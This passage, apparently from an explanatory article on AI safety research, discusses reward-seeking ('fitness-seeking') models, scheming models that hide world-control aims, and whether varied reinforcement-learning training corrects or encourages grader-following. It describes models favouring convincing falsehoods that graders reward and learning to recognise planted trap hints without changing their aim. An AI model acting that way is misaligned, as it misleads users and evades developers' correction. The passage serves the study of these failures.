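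How dangerous a reward-seeker is depends partly on which of these aims it has. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* compares fitness-seekers with schemers, AIs that hide a long-term aim requiring control over the world. Copies of a schemer share a goal and so have reason to cooperate, whereas copies of a fitness-seeker generally don't, because each cares about the reward for its own actions. Developers could also satisfy many fitness-seekers with few resources. Redwood Research therefore considers fitness-seekers safer in many ways, though it expects vastly superhuman ones to pose an enormous risk of loss of control. The grader gap doesn't settle whether a reward-seeker is instrumental, which matters for safety because an instrumental one may be a schemer.

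### Whether more varied training would help

In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small share of the training levels was enough to make agents pursue it. Højmark and colleagues doubt that a model that follows its grader could be corrected in the same way, by training it on tasks where the grader's approval and the intended goal differ. Their reason is that the proxy is now the source of the reward itself.

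When the coin was in the middle of the level, an agent that ran to the wall lost reward, and training corrected it. A task where the grader prefers a convincing falsehood to the truth also distinguishes a model that follows the grader from one that follows its users, but training corrects the model that follows its users. The guarantee that Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved for varied training levels assumes that the reward is correct in the levels that separate the goal from the proxy, but the tasks that separate these two models are exactly the ones where the reward is incorrect. If the developers repair the grader so that it prefers the truth, the two models again give the same answer and earn the same reward.

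A model can lose reward by being wrong about what the grader wants. Developers could exploit this by planting false hints about the grader and rewarding the model for ignoring them. A model that aims to serve users would ignore the hints, but a reward-seeker could also learn to ignore them by concluding that they are traps. Training would then have improved its beliefs about graders without changing its aim. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary evidence of this kind of failure from an earlier study by some of the same researchers. In that study, training against covert misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

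More varied training might even make reward-seeking more likely. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that quantifies the pressures making a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

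As the variety of training tasks increases, the strategy "work out what the grader wants and do it" gains on tricks that work for only one kind of task, provided that practice at working out one grader's wishes also helps with the next. Suppose a model makes 1,000 successful attempts in training, spread evenly across the kinds of task, and each success strengthens the strategies that contributed to it. A narrow trick can contribute to 100 successes if there are ten kinds of task, but to only one if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader wants can contribute to all 1,000 successes in both cases.

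*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy model of training. A strategy of reasoning about reward can be very improbable at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the tasks are varied enough. The boundary between where the strategy does and doesn't dominate is close to a straight line on logarithmic axes, so each tenfold drop in its initial probability can be offset by multiplying the variety of tasks by a roughly constant factor.

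These arguments compare reward-seeking with narrow tricks, but working out what the user wants and doing it is also a general strategy. It is useful in nearly every task, so varied training should favour it over narrow tricks for the same reason. Which of the two ends up stronger would then depend on other things, including how often the grader makes mistakes that the model can predict, and which strategy the model was already inclined to follow when reinforcement learning began. Varied training with very accurate graders might strengthen both about equally.

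The lesson of CoinRun is therefore compatible with the prediction of van der Weij and colleagues. Training on more varied tasks removes proxies, such as walls, corners and the colour yellow, that fail in some of those tasks. A grader's approval earns reward in every task, so removing the other proxies makes the model more likely to pursue it. To test this with the contrastive method, researchers could give copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, and then compare their grader gaps. They would have to repeat the comparison with graders that make more and fewer mistakes, because a larger collection of graders is likely to contain more flaws, which could also widen the gap after varied training.
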